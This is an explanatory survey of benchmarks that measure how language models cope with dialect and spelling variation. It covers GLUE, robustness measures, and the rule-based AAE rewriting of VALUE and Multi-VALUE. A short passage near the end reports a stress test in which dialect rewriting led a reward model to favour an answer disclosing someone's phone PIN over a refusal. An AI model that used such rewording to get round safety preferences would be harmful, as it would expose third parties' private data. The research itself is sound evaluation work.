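# Benchmarks for the robustness of language models to dialect and spelling variation

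## GLUE, language variation and the two things a test can ask for

Benchmarks for dialect and spelling variation measure whether a language model still answers correctly when a text departs from standard written English. Language models learn word patterns from very large amounts of text, and they tend to handle the common forms in that text better than the rare ones. Researchers usually build these benchmarks from an existing test. They rewrite its texts with the grammar of a dialect, misspellings or typing errors, and keep the original answers. Then they run the model on both versions and measure how far its score falls.

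The existing test is usually GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine English datasets that the field already considered hard and interesting. Each item has one or two texts, mostly short, and the model must return a label or, in one task, a number. Seven of the nine tasks matter for work on dialect and spelling.

| Task | What the model gets | What the answer means | Training items |
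|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | a sentence from a film review | the sentiment is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | the questions mean the same or they do not | 364,000 |
| MNLI | a premise and a hypothesis | the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither | 393,000 |
| QNLI | a question and a sentence from Wikipedia | the sentence contains the answer or it does not | 105,000 |
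| RTE | two texts from news or Wikipedia | the first entails the second or it does not | 2,500 |
| STS-B | two sentences from headlines, captions and similar sources | how similar the meanings are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| CoLA | a sentence from the linguistics literature | the sentence is grammatical English or it is not | 8,500 |

MNLI, QNLI and RTE are inference tasks: the model has to work out what follows from a text.

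Most of the tasks use accuracy, the share of right answers. QQP adds F1 because 63% of its pairs are not duplicates, so a model could get fairly high accuracy by always answering "no". F1 combines the share of true duplicates that a model finds with the share of its supposed duplicates that are real. STS-B uses correlation with human ratings. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and is 0 for uninformed guessing. An average over GLUE therefore mixes different units, and a two-point fall on CoLA does not mean two fewer right answers in a hundred.

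Wang and colleagues chose the datasets to cover a range of genres, sizes and levels of difficulty, but dialect was not one of their criteria. In their survey of the field, *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024) point out that standard English benchmarks in general contain mainly Standard American English (SAE). A high GLUE score is therefore evidence about how a model handles SAE, and how well it predicts performance on other kinds of English is unknown until somebody tests it.

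### Kinds of variation

*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) distinguishes lexical variation, or word choice ("lift" or "elevator"), from spelling variation ("u" or "you") and syntactic variation, or choice of construction ("I gave her the ball" or "I gave the ball to her"). Dialects differ in all of these. Joshi and colleagues give two examples: "I might could help you with that", a construction from the southern United States also found in Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, and "Inside tent can not see leh!", a sentence from Singapore. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many African Americans speak, "she at work" is a complete sentence. A single grammatical pattern like this omission of "is" is called a dialect feature.

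It also matters whether the variation is systematic. "She at work" follows the grammar of AAE, "labour" follows British spelling, and "doin" reflects an informal pronunciation that a writer may intend. "Teh" for "the" is usually a typo. Research on language technology has often called all of these "noise", but *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) shows that the word fits poorly. Linguists who study learners distinguish errors, which come from not knowing a form, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. Sociolinguists object to the term "misspelling" because it presumes that the writer got the spelling wrong, and they prefer "spelling variation". Writers also change spellings on purpose, stretching "wow" for emphasis or disguising a word to get past a content filter. Pairs like "labor" and "labour" have no single standard form to correct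 towards, so a system should process both about equally well.

A three-point drop on typos occasionally affects nearly everyone who types, while a three-point drop on AAE grammar affects the same speakers whenever they write that way. The border between the two kinds of variation is not sharp (a learner's errors can be very regular, and some people write "teh" as a joke), but a benchmark that mixes them in one score makes it hard to tell which users are affected.

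### How a rare spelling reaches the model

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most recent large models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, roughly single characters in English, and repeatedly merges pieces that often appear next to each other in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common spellings end up as one token and rare spellings stay in pieces. "Doing" may be a single token while "doin" becomes "do" and "in", and the model then has to learn what the combination means. In examples from Wegmann and colleagues, a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 500 tokens splits "teh" into three letters, one with 32,000 splits it into "te" and "h", and one with 64,000 keeps it whole. "Jumper", the ordinary British word for a sweater, is also in two pieces at 32,000 and whole at 64,000. Because the method relies only on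 frequency, it can split a typo and a correct British word in the same way. Dropping "is" from a sentence, however, leaves the remaining words intact, so dialect grammar probably doesn't hurt a model in the same way that typos do.

### The design and what it needs

Researchers start with an item (x, y), where x is the text and y is the correct answer. They apply a transformation T, which automatically rewrites x and should change its form but keep its meaning. This gives a second item, (T(x), y), with the same answer. They then run the model on both texts and compare the results.

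Wegmann and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of questions from QQP that is labelled "duplicate". One is "How do I hire an ethical hacker?" and the other asks where to find ethical hackers. The first question becomes "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?" in the dialect version and "Hjw fo I hie an ehtical hacker?" in the typo version. The label stays the same in both, and a person who understands the questions would agree with it.

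The comparison is valid only if the transformation is label-preserving, meaning that the original answer is still correct afterward. One wrong letter can change the correct answer. If "not" is mistyped as "now" in "the film is not good", the review becomes positive but the benchmark still lists it as negative, so a model that reads the new sentence correctly loses a point. CoLA poses a deeper problem because its answers are judgments about a sentence's form, which these transformations change.

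Label preservation is necessary but not sufficient. The model, the instructions and the answer options must stay the same, or the difference in scores has more than one possible cause. The rewritten text should resemble something people write. "Hjw fo I hie an ehtical hacker?" has typos in four of its seven words, and a model that fails on it may still handle ordinary careless typing. The transformation must also change enough of the text, because every unchanged item pulls the measured drop in scores towards zero. Finally, the drop must be larger than chance would produce on a test of that size.

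A recent French benchmark deals with most of this. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 4,200 questions from seven kinds of task and made a lightly and a heavily altered version of each by removing apostrophes, removing accents or adding keyboard typos. They kept the answers, the order of the options and any numbers unchanged. Two language models checked whether the answer to every question still held in its altered versions. Three human annotators reviewed 236 of them, and the team replaced four after these checks. Few needed replacing, but the edits were mild. Even the heavy version altered only about one word in ten, or one in twenty for apostrophes.

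On the heavy version, the six models that Yu and colleagues tested lost between 0.63 and 1.79 percentage points of accuracy. Even with 3,360 test questions, the loss was statistically significant for only two of the six. Qwen3-14B's loss of 1.31 points was significant, but Gemma-3-4B's loss of 1.34 was not, probably because the smaller model changed more answers both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which made a similar net loss harder to distinguish from chance. Many published differences between dialect and standard text are about this size, so a one-point difference deserves suspicion until someone has run a paired test, which compares a model's two answers to each question.

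### Robustness and sensitivity

So far a good model has been one whose answers stay put when the form changes. For some tasks that would be a defect. Take two short texts:

- "I learned the guitar as a child."
- "I learnt an instrument as a child."

In an inference task, the model has to say whether the second text follows from the first. Here it does, because a guitar is an instrument. "Learned" and "learnt" are two spellings of the same past tense, so swapping them should not change the answer. Robustness to variation means giving the same correct answer whichever form the text uses.

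Now suppose the question is whether one person wrote both texts. The mention of the guitar hardly helps answer it. "Learnt" is chiefly British and "learned" is the usual American form, so the spelling weakly suggests that two people wrote them. Plenty of people use both forms, but there is little other evidence, and a model that ignores the spelling has even less to go on. Sensitivity to variation means detecting such differences and using them where the task depends on them.

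A single model can both register a spelling and ignore it when the question is about meaning. It can also fail at both. No robustness test can show whether a model gave stable answers because it understood both forms or because it discarded the difference early on, as a program would if it converted every text to American spelling. That program would be perfectly robust to "learnt" but couldn't use the spelling to tell authors apart. A second test, in which the answer depends on the form, is needed to distinguish the two cases.

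Wegmann and colleagues, who built their study around this contrast, concede that real tasks do not divide cleanly. Features of form, such as the lengthened vowel in "cooool", help a model judge sentiment, and features of content, such as topic, help with authorship tasks. The contrast describes which signal a task should mainly rely on.

The literature uses "sensitivity" inconsistently. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which describes a platform for ranking models, uses a weak model's "sensitivity to fairness and robustness perturbations" to mean that its predictions change when they should not. In the title of Wegmann and colleagues' paper, "sensitive" describes tokenizers whose output depends on the form of the text, which may be good or bad. It is clearest to reserve "sensitivity" for the desired detection and use of form, and to call an unwanted fall in score a lack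 of robustness.

### Four measures of robustness

Researchers report robustness in several ways, and the same results can look reassuring or alarming depending on which one they choose. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 MNLI items right on the original texts. On the rewritten texts, it still gets 68 of those 80 right but gets the other 12 wrong. Of the 20 items it first got wrong, it now gets 8 right, gives the other wrong label for 2 and repeats the same wrong label for 10. Its new score is 68 + 8 = 76.

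| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | original accuracy minus new accuracy | 80 - 76 = 4 points |
| Relative drop | drop in points divided by original accuracy | 4 / 80 = 5% |
| Flip rate | originally right answers that turn wrong, divided by all originally right answers | 12 / 80 = 15% |
| Unchanged predictions | items with the same prediction before and after, right or wrong, divided by all items | (68 + 10) / 100 = 78% |

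The drop in points is the easiest measure to read, but it leaves out the most. Twelve answers got worse and eight got better, so most of the losses cancel out, even though the eight improvements don't help people whose questions are among the twelve. If 12 wrong answers had turned right instead of 8, the score would have stayed at 80 and the drop would have been zero, but the flip rate would still have been 15%.

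*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) documented cancellation on this scale by comparing language models with compressed copies of themselves. Across six ways of storing a model's numbers less precisely, accuracy on seven tasks changed by no more than 2%, while as many as 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Gains can offset losses, even though there are more right answers to lose and more ways to be wrong, because wrong answers change more easily. They have a smaller margin, which is the gap in probability between the model's top answer and its runner-up. In one 70-billion-parameter model, compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones on a multiple-choice exam. The study altered the models and left the text alone, so its figures do not carry over to dialect or typos, but the arithmetic does and the mechanism probably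 does too. Its "flips" also differ from the flip rate above, because they count changes in both directions and divide by all items, which would give 20% in the example.

Relative drop expresses a loss as a share of the score on clean text, which helps when comparing models with different starting points. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), very heavy typos reduced one family of models' accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from around 40% to around 27%, a relative drop of about a third. The measure is misleading near chance level, though. On a two-way task with balanced answers, a fall from 55% to 50% is a relative drop of only 9%, but the model has lost the slight ability it had and now does no better than chance.

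The flip rate shows harm that the net drop hides, but it doesn't measure how accurate the model was to begin with. A model with 40 right answers that keeps all 40 has a flip rate of zero. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of how option order affects multiple-choice tests, makes the same point about its own flip rate, noting that an item does not flip if the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

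The share of unchanged predictions, which Dynaboard uses as its robustness measure, goes furthest in this direction. Ma and colleagues applied typos, spelling errors, changed punctuation and similar edits, then counted how many predictions stayed the same, whether or not they were correct. In the invented example, the ten wrong answers that stay the same raise the figure, and the eight that become correct lower it. In Ma and colleagues' results, a baseline that always gives the same label scores a perfect 100 for robustness on inference but only 32.4 on the ordinary performance measure. The simple classifier FastText also scores higher for robustness than the far more capable BERT, 69.1 against 66.4, although its performance is 31.3 and BERT's is 64.8. Dynaboard's overall ranking gives half the weight to performance, which keeps such models off the top, but the robustness column alone does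 not take performance into account.

All four measures detect a change only when the model's answer switches to a different label. A model can also become less sure of a right answer while still choosing it. Yu and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which shows how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, the loss of accuracy on heavily altered French was not significant, but the Brier score was significantly worse even on the lightly altered version.

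## VALUE: GLUE rewritten with features of African American English

*VALUE* (Vernacular Language Understanding Evaluation; Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known benchmark of this design for African American English. It uses a program to turn the SAE sentences in the seven GLUE tasks described above into AAE, and keeps the original answers. The program has eleven rules, mostly for grammar, and a word list for vocabulary and spelling.

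Ziems and colleagues also tried STRAP, a neural model that paraphrases a text and then rewrites the paraphrase in a chosen style. It produced livelier sentences, turning "absurdly suspicious" into "weird as hell". But it also removed the name Cochran from a sentence about him, and it reduced another sentence to little more than "yea" over and over. Losing content like this can change the right answer in an inference task. Rules are duller but safer, and researchers can switch on one rule at a time to see what a single dialect feature does to a model. (AAVENUE, a later benchmark, went back to rewriting by a language model.)

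### The eleven rules

The program first analyzes the structure of the sentence with spaCy, a free language-processing library. SpaCy gives each word a part-of-speech tag, such as VBZ for a third-person singular verb in the present tense. It also produces a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link as subject, object, negation and so on. Most rules check these tags and links, then edit the sentence. These rules run before the word list because they need a parse of the SAE sentence.

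The rule for uninflected verbs is one of the simplest. In "She studies linguistics", "studies" has the tag VBZ, so the program replaces it with the form that goes with "I" and gets "She study linguistics". It does the same to past-tense verbs, but the only visible change is from "were" to "was". The rule relies on spaCy's tags, so it can change a noun that spaCy mistakes for a verb. It also wrongly edits fixed phrases such as "just goes to show".

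Dropping "is" or "are" takes more checking, because AAE speakers can omit the verb only roughly where SAE speakers can contract it. SAE speakers can contract "We are better than before" to "We're better than before", so AAE speakers can say "We better than before". SAE speakers can't contract "they are" in "I know how good they are", and AAE speakers keep the verb there too. The program therefore drops the verb only where a contraction would be possible and the verb isn't negated. It handles other auxiliaries separately, so that "I have seen him" becomes "I seen him", and it does not delete modal verbs such as "can". These checks miss some cases, such as "Max's old is even better", said of wine, where AAE speakers would keep the verb because the noun is missing.

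To apply negative concord to "He doesn't have a camera", the program uses a parse that links "n't" to "have" as a negation and "camera" to "have" as its object. It checks that the object is indefinite, as "a" shows, and that it isn't a name, a pronoun or an already negative word like "nothing". It then makes the object negative too. With the verb uninflected, the result is "He don't have no camera". Negative concord is regular grammar, and AAE shares it with other vernacular dialects, according to ORAAL, a University of Oregon resource on African American language. A model that handles it poorly will therefore also fail many people who don't speak AAE.

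| Rule | What the program looks for | Example of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary dropping | "is" or "are" where SAE allows a contraction; most other auxiliaries | "We are better" → "We better" |
| "Done" and "been" | "have" with a past participle; a past verb with a time phrase | "I had written it" → "I done wrote it" |
| "Ass" constructions | a pronoun that is the object of a verb; an adjective that allows degrees | "asking him" → "asking his ass" |
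| Existential "it" or "dey" | "there" as an empty subject | "There is some milk" → "It's some milk" |
| Future "gon" and "finna" | future markers such as "will" | "They will lose" → "They gon lose" |
| "Have" to "got" | "have" or "has" with an object | "have to" → "got to" |
| Uninflected verbs | tags for present and simple past verbs | "She studies" → "She study" |
| Negative concord | a negated verb with an indefinite object | "doesn't have a camera" → "don't have no camera" |
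| Negative inversion | a negative subject at the start of a clause | "Nobody can hear you" → "Can't nobody hear you" |
| Null genitive | the possessive ending | "Rolanda's bed" → "Rolanda bed" |
| Relative pronoun dropping | "who" or "that" in a relative clause | "the ones that face us" → "the ones face us" |

The rules make some errors in the outputs that Ziems and colleagues published. The check for indefinite objects should leave "the analyses" unchanged, but in one MNLI item "not to perform the analyses" becomes "not to perform no analyses", which could easily mean something else. In another, about a person who doesn't care for snow peas, the program puts "no" in the middle of the noun phrase and produces "fa snow no peas". For past events with a time phrase, the program picks "done" or "been" at random, although "done" marks an action as completed and "been" places it in the remote past.

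### The word list

Ziems and colleagues knew of no comprehensive AAE dictionary, so they built a word list from a collection of tweets called TwitterAAE. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) describes how the collection was built. The method relies on the link between AAE speakers and African American neighborhoods. A statistical model compares the words in tweets with census data and estimates how much of each tweet's wording is associated with African Americans.

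From these tweets, Ziems and colleagues trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of 200 numbers, or vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "with" and "wit" end up close together. The small difference between them should partly reflect the kind of writing in which each appears. To isolate that difference, the team took a set S of known pairs, subtracted the AAE vector from the SAE vector in each pair, and averaged the results:

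c = (1/|S|) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of the SAE word in pair i, yᵢ is the vector of its AAE counterpart, and |S| is the number of pairs. Subtraction removes most of what the two words share, including their meaning, and averaging reduces the influence of differences specific to any one pair. The result, c, is the dialect axis, which points from AAE forms towards SAE forms in the embedding space.

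The method comes from *Inducing a lexicon of sociolinguistic variables from code-mixed text* (Shoemark, Kirby and Goldwater, 2018), which applied it to Scottish, British and American English as well as AAE. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program drops candidate pairs whose similarity is below the lower quartile for the known pairs, which is meant to ensure that the two words have similar meanings. It then ranks the remaining pairs by cos(c, wᵢ − wⱼ), which is high when the difference between the two words' vectors points along the dialect axis, c.

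VALUE's automatic filter left 2,460 pairs. Some were mismatches like "mom" and "gramps", because embeddings also put related words close together. The team removed such pairs by hand and kept 1,988, or 81%. That share is surprisingly high, since Shoemark and colleagues accepted only 74% of the top 100 pairs and about half of the top 300 when they checked their own SAE–AAE output. They required each word to belong clearly to one variety and the two words to be interchangeable in grammar and meaning. VALUE's standard was probably looser. In the published sample of its word list, "probably" can turn into "def", short for "definitely", and "dude" can turn into respellings of a racial slur.

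The ten known pairs that VALUE used may have skewed the list towards informal spelling. They include "the"/"tha", "just"/"jus" and "going"/"goin", and are exactly the top ten results of Shoemark and colleagues' system. All ten pair a word with a respelling of it, unlike "friend" and "homie", which are different words. Rewritten sentences in VALUE contain "u" for "you" and "r" for "are", which people of every background use in text messages. Some of the measured drop in performance on "dialect" may therefore come from texting spellings.

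The program replaces every listed word it finds, regardless of context, and picks at random when a word has several variants. In one MNLI item, the premise is "Oh, sorry, wrong church", and the program changes the hypothesis from "It was the right church" to "It was the rite church". Ziems and colleagues concede that this is unfairly ambiguous, because a rite is also a religious ceremony. In another item, the program changes the street name Back Lane to "Bacc Lane" in the hypothesis but not in the premise.

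### Validation by speakers in Atlanta

To check whether the grammar rules produce real AAE, the team worked with DataWorks, a Georgia Tech program that involves people from underrepresented groups in data work. The annotators were AAE speakers from Atlanta's Black community who were paid for their work, and four of them volunteered to help design the task.

In early rounds, annotators disagreed more about whether a sentence would be socially awkward to say than about its grammar. The team therefore asked about grammar and social acceptability separately, rating the latter on a ten-point scale from "not very cool" to "cool". The word "acceptability" reminded annotators of a long history of calling AAE incorrect, so the team reworded the grammar question to ask whether the words and their order make sense. Annotators disliked the spelling "dey" for "there are", which came from the linguistics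 literature, and some suggested "dey're". They also found the "ass" constructions sensitive, since outsiders often mistake them for swearing, and the team left the rule for them out of the validation. Annotators reported that some original GLUE sentences were highly offensive, such as those mentioning sexual violence, and the team filtered those out.

Three annotators then judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. The table shows how often at least two of them, and how often all three, accepted a rule's change.

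| Rule | Cases | Accepted by at least two | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null genitive | 573 | 97.9% | 85.3% |
| Uninflected verbs | 761 | 97.1% | 82.3% |
| Auxiliary dropping | 638 | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| "Have" to "got" | 290 | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Negative concord | 584 | 95.9% | 73.6% |
| "Done" and "been" | 670 | 95.4% | 72.7% |
| Future "gon" and "finna" | 197 | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Negative inversion | 101 | 95.0% | 69.3% |
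| Relative pronoun dropping | 489 | 94.1% | 58.3% |
| Existential "it" or "dey" | 304 | 91.4% | 57.9% |

Agreement between the annotators looks poor beside these figures. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.26. However, alpha tends to be low when nearly every answer is "yes", because annotators would then agree most of the time by chance. Suppose all three accept 77 of 100 changes, two accept another 19, and nobody accepts the last 4, which is close to the figures for auxiliary dropping. Two annotators then agree 87% of the time on average, but they would agree 81% of the time by chance, so alpha is only about 0.3. For this reason, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which introduces a collection of AAE tweets with SAE translations, reports a different coefficient. Its three AAE-speaking annotators all agreed on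 whether meaning was preserved in 91.3% of cases.

So 0.26 doesn't show that the rules are bad. The last column of the table is more worrying, because at least one of three speakers objected to about four changes in ten for both existential "it" or "dey" and relative pronouns. Some objections arose because much of GLUE comes from news and other formal writing, where some annotators weren't used to seeing dialect. Others were about grammar. For example, some annotators held that existential "it" does not belong in questions, so "is there a place?" should not become "is it a place?"

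The validation also showed annotators sentences with only the grammar changes, so they never judged the word list, which altered 69% of MNLI items and 64% of SST-2 items. They also didn't judge the "ass" rule, which stayed in the benchmark and altered about 30% of the items in both tasks and 48% in RTE. The published shares for QQP look like a mistake, since they have the existential rule changing 63% of the questions. The question "Do the words make sense?" also doesn't test whether the GLUE answer still holds, because a sentence can make sense in AAE without keeping its original meaning.

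### The gold test set

Because of such errors, Ziems and colleagues also built a gold test set checked by speakers of AAE. These annotators read rewritten GLUE sentences and either confirmed that each one sounded natural or wrote their own AAE version of the original. CoLA has no gold set because it was unclear how to translate an ungrammatical SAE sentence into ungrammatical AAE.

| Task | Confirmed program output | Written by speakers | Total | Share from the program |
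|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,489 | 930 | 4,419 | 79% |
| QNLI | 2,690 | 633 | 3,323 | 81% |
| QQP | 2,932 | 2,696 | 5,628 | 52% |
| RTE | 547 | 182 | 792 | 69% |
| SST-2 | 404 | 188 | 592 | 68% |
| STS-B | 1,608 | 474 | 2,082 | 77% |

(The published RTE counts add up to 729, not 792.)

Most of the gold set is therefore text that the program generated. If a model scores about the same on the synthetic and gold versions, one reason is that the two versions contain many sentences of the same kind. The sentences that speakers wrote themselves would test the rules better, but Ziems and colleagues do not report separate scores for them.

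### How RoBERTa scored

Ziems and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters that researchers train further on each task. The table gives averages over three training runs. "Grammar" means text rewritten with the rules alone, and "full" adds the word list. The last three columns are for a model trained on both the original GLUE data and its AAE version.

| Task | SAE-trained: SAE | Grammar | Full | Gold | Trained on both: SAE | Full | Gold |
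|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 94.8 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| QNLI | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 89.8 |
| MNLI | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| STS-B | 89.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| CoLA | 56.3 | 55.7 | 55.6 | – | 57.8 | 56.5 | – |

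The SAE-trained model lost 2.2 points on SST-2 when it read the full AAE version, 1.4 on QNLI and 0.8 on MNLI. On most tasks, grammar alone accounts for more than half of the loss, and better coverage of AAE vocabulary would not fix that part. The drops are small for such heavily rewritten text, and they resemble the one-point differences that Yu and colleagues found hard to distinguish from chance. In the caption to its results, VALUE describes the gaps as significant without naming a test. Still, scores fell on six of the seven tasks, which would be unlikely if the differences were all noise.

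On RTE, by contrast, the SAE-trained model scored 1.4 points higher on AAE than on the original text. Ziems and colleagues suggest that RTE results are erratic because the training set is so small, and other evidence supports them. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) trained an older model, BERT-base, twice on RTE, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting conditions. One run reached 67.2% accuracy and the other 63.2%. Since the seed alone can make that much difference, a 1.4-point gain is weak evidence of an effect of dialect.

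The gold scores are slightly lower than the synthetic ones on every task, but for SST-2 the difference is 0.4 points on a set of 592 items, where sampling error is about two points either way. There is also no SAE score for just the sentences in the gold set, so part of the fall from 94.6 to 92.0 could come from those sentences being harder.

Training on both varieties recovers much of the loss. On the full AAE version of SST-2, the score rises from 92.4 to 93.9, and on SAE text it does not fall. (The "1.5% drop on SST-2" that Ziems and colleagues report is this gap between the two models on the same AAE text.) On the gold set the gain is 1.2 points. But the same program produced the extra training data and most of the gold set, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to that program. The model was also trained on twice as many texts. A comparison with training on some other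 kind of rewritten English would have shown how much the AAE features themselves contributed.

The baseline could also have been stronger. Xie and colleagues got 87.6% on MNLI with RoBERTa-base, four points more than VALUE reports for the same model. The drop on AAE might be smaller or larger for a better-trained RoBERTa.

### Which features turn right answers wrong

Ziems and colleagues next applied rules one at a time to the hypothesis in each MNLI item and left the premise alone. Write T for a rule, x⁰ for the premise, x¹ for the hypothesis, y for the correct answer and f for the SAE-trained model. The set X_T contains the items that the rule changes and the model originally got right:

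X_T = {(x⁰, x¹) : T(x¹) ≠ x¹ and f(x⁰, x¹) = y}

The flip rate, restricted here to items that the rule affects, is then:

r_T = |{(x⁰, x¹) in X_T : f(x⁰, T(x¹)) ≠ y}| / |X_T|

The number of new errors in the table follows from the published rates.

| Feature | Flip rate | Items in X_T | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative inversion | 9.09% | 11 | 1 |
| Negative concord | 6.88% | 625 | 43 |
| Word list | 5.92% | 4,902 | 290 |
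| Relative pronoun dropping | 5.86% | 324 | 19 |
| Auxiliary dropping | 4.20% | 1,477 | 62 |
| "Done" and "been" | 3.06% | 457 | 14 |
| Uninflected verbs | 2.88% | 1,526 | 44 |

Negative inversion has the highest error rate, but the model made only one mistake in eleven cases. The premise was that commercial calculation isn't sufficient to explain a man's stand. The hypothesis became "Won't nothing be enough to explain his strong opinion", and the model changed its answer from neutral to entailment. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%. Ziems and colleagues warn about the small sample in a footnote, but in their table caption they still call this feature the most challenging.

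Negative concord is a better candidate. It has 625 cases, and its flip rate is more than twice that of uninflected verbs. In about two thirds of the errors, the model wrongly switched to "contradiction". It seems to treat an extra "no" as a sign that the hypothesis denies the premise. However, the category isn't limited to negative concord, since two of the six examples that Ziems and colleagues print for it only change "is not" to "ain't", without adding a second negative. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* offers some independent support. It found that six much larger models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, tended to prefer SAE continuations of AAE tweets, and that the preference was strongest for sentences with clause-level features, above all negative concord.

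The word list's 5.92% can be consistent with a total loss of only 0.8 points on MNLI because the two figures have different denominators and gains can offset many of the new errors. VALUE's MNLI set has 9,682 items, so 290 new errors are 3.0% of the whole set. If the word swaps led the model to correct about 210 of the roughly 1,590 items it originally got wrong, the net loss would be about 80 items, or 0.8 points. Correcting that many, 13% of the wrong answers, is plausible given how easily wrong answers change. Ziems and colleagues do not report the gains, so this is only a consistency check. The full benchmark also applies every rule and rewrites both premises and hypotheses, which may restore some of the word overlap lost when only one side is changed.

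Inference models often rely on word overlap, predicting entailment when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. After word substitutions, the most common error was to label an entailment as neutral, as one would expect if the substitutions had reduced that overlap.

Answers can also flip from right to wrong without any change in dialect. When Xie and colleagues retrained BERT-base on MNLI with a new seed, accuracy changed by 0.27 points, but 3.56% of all answers went from right to wrong. That is 4.2% of the originally right answers, the same as VALUE's rate for auxiliary dropping. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because one comes from retraining a model and the other from rewriting text. Still, showing that AAE grammar specifically causes the flips would require making equally large edits within SAE and counting those flips too.

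Faulty rules cause some of the flips. AAE speakers can say "It's a whole lot of people don't wanna go to hell" without "who". But the program drops "who" and "that" from relative clauses generally, so "Most people who read a book" becomes "Most people read a book". The new sentence makes a different claim, so a model can be right to change its answer.

### Too much dialect, or too little

Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that VALUE exaggerates the dialect. Their program inserts a feature almost wherever it can, because they wanted a stress test. Real speakers choose which features to use, and the number varies with their age, where they live and the people they are with. Feature density, the number of dialect features in a text relative to its length, is therefore higher in VALUE than in most AAE writing. The program also puts features in unlikely contexts, such as a sentence about a sixteenth-century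 church reformer that now describes him dealing with a "too soft-ass Umiliati order of Catholic laymen".

In other ways VALUE has too little of the dialect. It lacks the habitual "be" of "he be working", one of the best-known features of AAE, and the annotators pointed out sentences where it belonged. The rules come mostly from studies of speech, and people may write the dialect differently. All the annotators were from Atlanta. The rewritten sentences also keep the topics and roughly the word order of the GLUE originals. Ziems and colleagues accept that synthetic text cannot capture the social side of the dialect and advise developers to test finished products on text from real speakers.

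Later researchers have still reused parts of VALUE. *DADA* (2023) trains a small add-on module for each rule. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) applies ten of the rules, along with respellings based on AAE pronunciation, to a test of reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. On average, the seventeen reward models tested picked the better answer about four percentage points less often on the AAE version, and the loss was significant for twelve. This average loss is larger than RoBERTa's on any GLUE task, though the grammar rules are largely the same, so VALUE's small drops don't mean that these features are harmless elsewhere. When "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one model that had scored a refusal higher now gave the higher score to an answer that gave out a PIN. Mire and colleagues note, however,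 that the rewritten text is not always natural.

Researchers disagree about whether synthetic AAE overstates or understates the effects of real AAE. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test suite that borrows only VALUE's word list, expects the word swaps to overstate the gap between dialects and does not regard them as a strong simulation of AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites two 2025 studies for the view that synthetic AAE understates real effects. Both could be right, because packing in features and swapping words blindly should make a text harder than ordinary AAE, while leaving out habitual "be" and everything else the rules don't cover should make it easier. VALUE's scores can't show which effect is larger, since even its gold set started from SAE sentences.

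## Multi-VALUE: rules for 50 varieties of English

VALUE's eleven rules cover one dialect. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 50 varieties of English and 189 dialect features. Its program rewrites SAE text with grammar from a chosen variety. It accepts any English text, so researchers can use it well beyond GLUE. *DIA-HARM* (2026) uses it to test disinformation detectors in 50 dialects, and Wegmann and colleagues used it to make GLUE-dialect.

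Multi-VALUE has no general word list. Ziems and colleagues left vocabulary out because general rules describe it poorly and because many dialects lack the text collections a program could learn it from. Texting spellings such as "u", which complicate VALUE's results, therefore can't explain a lower score on Multi-VALUE. But it also can't measure how well a model handles a dialect's vocabulary.

### From an atlas to code

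The rules come from eWAVE, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, a free database of grammatical differences. The atlas's *Introduction*, by Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, describes 235 features in 12 areas of grammar, such as pronouns, negation and relative clauses. For each of 77 varieties, an expert rated how common every feature is. Multi-VALUE turns each rating into a probability of applying the feature where a sentence allows it.

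| eWAVE rating | Meaning | Probability in Multi-VALUE |
|---|---|---|
| A | pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| B | neither pervasive nor extremely rare | 60% |
| C | exists, but extremely rare | 30% |
| D | known to be absent | 0% |
| ? | no information | 0% |

(A further rating, X, marks features that the structure of a variety rules out.)

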